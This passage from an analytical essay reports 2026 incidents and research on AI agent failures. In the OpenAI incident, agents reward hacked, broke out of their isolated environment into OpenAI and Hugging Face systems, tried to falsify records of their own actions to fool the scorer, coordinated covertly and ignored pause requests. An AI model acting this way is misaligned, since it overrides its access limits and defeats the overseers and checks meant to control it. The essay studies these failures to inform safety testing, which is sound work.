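$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{conditions}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{conditions})$$

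Staged tests estimate how often a model does harm when the conditions for it arise. Anthropic says it does not know how often those conditions arise in ordinary use. Suppose they arise in one job in 100,000, and the model then does harm 30 percent of the time. If agents running on that model do 100 million jobs a day, they would cause 300 harmful incidents a day, even though nearly every user would describe the model as well behaved.

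Selected cases such as the gym booking provide almost no evidence about either factor, because people don't write to newspapers about agents that book a class in the usual way. The cases do prove that such behaviour can happen, and researchers can use them to decide what to test. Before its own incidents, Anthropic had never given its models a security exercise that had mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution.

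Staged tests can overstate how often a model would do harm in real work, a problem the blackmail tests also had. The two newer models did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Suppose a model reaches that conclusion in half of all staged runs and does harm in 60 percent of those. The measured rate of harm is then 30 percent. If the model wrongly reaches the same conclusion in 5 percent of real jobs of this kind, and again does harm in 60 percent of those, the real rate is 3 percent. But 5 percent may be too low, because Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that its surroundings were simulated while it was on the real internet, and held to that conclusion for most of a very long run.

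### Cheating the scorer

In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got out of their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking, or getting a high score by unintended means, as one of the main causes. In the classic case of reward hacking, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. This behaviour fits the model of a literal genie, with the scoring rule as the request.

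Another cause was persistence on tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so a task from this group was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. This may be partly because agents that had solved their tasks had no reason to keep working long enough to find the board. But OpenAI also found that agents rarely gave up, and that some turned to riskier methods as they reasoned more.

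The agents' behaviour after finding the answers reveals more about their aim. Most of them got the correct answer early, through a general method of cheating. If they had wanted only the answer, they would have stopped there. But they had read that the scorer might also check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, so they carried on for days trying to get round that check. OpenAI's own scorer did not make the check, and the extra work did not improve their scores.

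In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) says she had assumed that the agents broke in to steal answers. She was one of three investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, who worked at OpenAI for six days (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted information about the scorer so that they could fool it. Some also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions to fool the scorer, which none of the Claude models had done in Anthropic's four incidents.

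This is probably the best real example of effort that continues after a task looks finished. The agents resembled a broom that has filled the cauldron but distrusts the gauge. However, they thought their answers were quite likely to fail, whereas the broom goes on working to remove a doubt of one in ten thousand, which no agent in these reports has done.

Training can strengthen this kind of persistence. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run used in developing the model chiefly responsible, and that the training then reinforced it. Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack on eight of its production models, and none attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked in 38 percent of runs. This fits Soares's argument that rewarding success strengthens whatever keeps a system going, though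 it also matters which successes the trainer rewards.

Developers can also reward stopping. Anthropic had some training tasks where a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and only accepting failure earned a reward. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. It suspected that the tasks made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them much more usable, so it kept that version. It now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake. When it later trained a mid-training copy of the model on more tasks of this general kind, the copy's score for biased reasoning averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

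The decision is a small example of Gwern's argument about competition, since the more persistent model was also more pleasant to use. The usual picture of a single drive fits Mythos 5 poorly. It reasoned its way past warnings in one task, but nearly a fifth of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning involved an excuse for giving up.

### Agents that gave up their own task

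The oracle, genie and relentless agent models don't account for agents risking their own tasks to help each other, as some of the OpenAI agents did. About 1,200 of them, each with its own task and supposed to work alone, found one another and began to share discoveries. Learning how the scorer worked sometimes required an agent to risk failing its own task. Cotra reports that agents often pressed each other to accept such sacrifices, "in a very human way", and that several volunteers ended their runs early.

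A relentless agent would not volunteer to end its own run to help the others. Even if it estimated only a 1 percent chance of solving its task, it would lose that chance and gain nothing, because it would no longer be there to use what the others learned. An agent that gave every agent's task equal weight would make the sacrifice, so one might try to make the model fit by treating the whole group as a single maximiser.

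But the group was a poor maximiser. OpenAI says it "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some read the message board, called the activity unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack an outside company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It apparently accepted a stranger's instruction as authorisation, which is the kind of mistake a genie could make about whose requests to obey.

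OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents work in teams. The players-of-characters account supports a similar explanation, since a model placed among colleagues with a shared project has been trained on a great deal of text about how colleagues behave. Both explanations came after the event, and neither would have led anyone to expect agents to volunteer.

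In a test it built afterwards, OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. This strongly supports the rule, introduced with the Genie coefficient, of testing each model in several harnesses. The result is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive inside the model, unless the harness only suppressed that drive.

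### Incoherent failures

A different account of AI failure says that it mostly comes from muddle. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure how much of a model's error is consistent. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance is the scatter around it. Their measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose two agents each pass 60 percent of the tests on a programming job. One fails the same tests every time, so its error is all bias and its incoherence is 0. The other has a 60 percent chance of passing each test on each attempt. Its squared bias is 0.4² = 0.16, its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and its incoherence is 0.24/0.40, or 60 percent. A relentless agent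 with the wrong goal should fail consistently, like the first agent.

The AI models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, behaved more incoherently as their work got longer. This held for science questions, programming and questions about safety. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern, because longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent than shorter ones and about equally accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, which isn't what one would expect of a machine trying to avoid being switched off.

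In one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions but, if anything, less coherent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a surface. The larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. They conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail in the manner of an industrial accident than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

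Part of the theoretical case for this is weak. The paper argues that a language model is one of an enormous range of possible systems, and that only a vanishingly small fraction of them maximise some fixed quantity. The classic argument for catastrophe used the same idea to reach the opposite conclusion, treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. But training doesn't pick systems or goals at random, and a system can be dangerous without exactly maximising anything.

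The measurements are sound, but they cover tasks with a known right answer, where the training had rewarded roughly what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues say that when the training objective is badly specified, they would expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve. Reward hacking is an example. OpenAI's agents took plenty of muddled actions in July, but many of the agents were trying to fool the same scorer. The paper's models also date from 2025, and their longest tasks were short compared with the runs of ten hours or more in Anthropic's incidents.

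So far, the agents of 2026 support AI Frontiers' claim that language models are not maximisers. They took a way out when somebody offered one, dropped a goal when a stranger proposed another, and needed excuses. But they also did serious damage without being maximisers, while working on exercises that had no value outside the test.

An agent's results can vary even when its aim stays the same. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, one run might count as severely harmful because the model faked an identity, and another because it broke into a stranger's system. A measure based on outcomes would count this variety as incoherence, though the model was trying to finish the same exercise in both runs. To distinguish varied methods from incoherent aims, researchers would have to score the purpose of each step as well as its effect, and Mythos 5's own account of its purposes was the least reliable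 part of the log.
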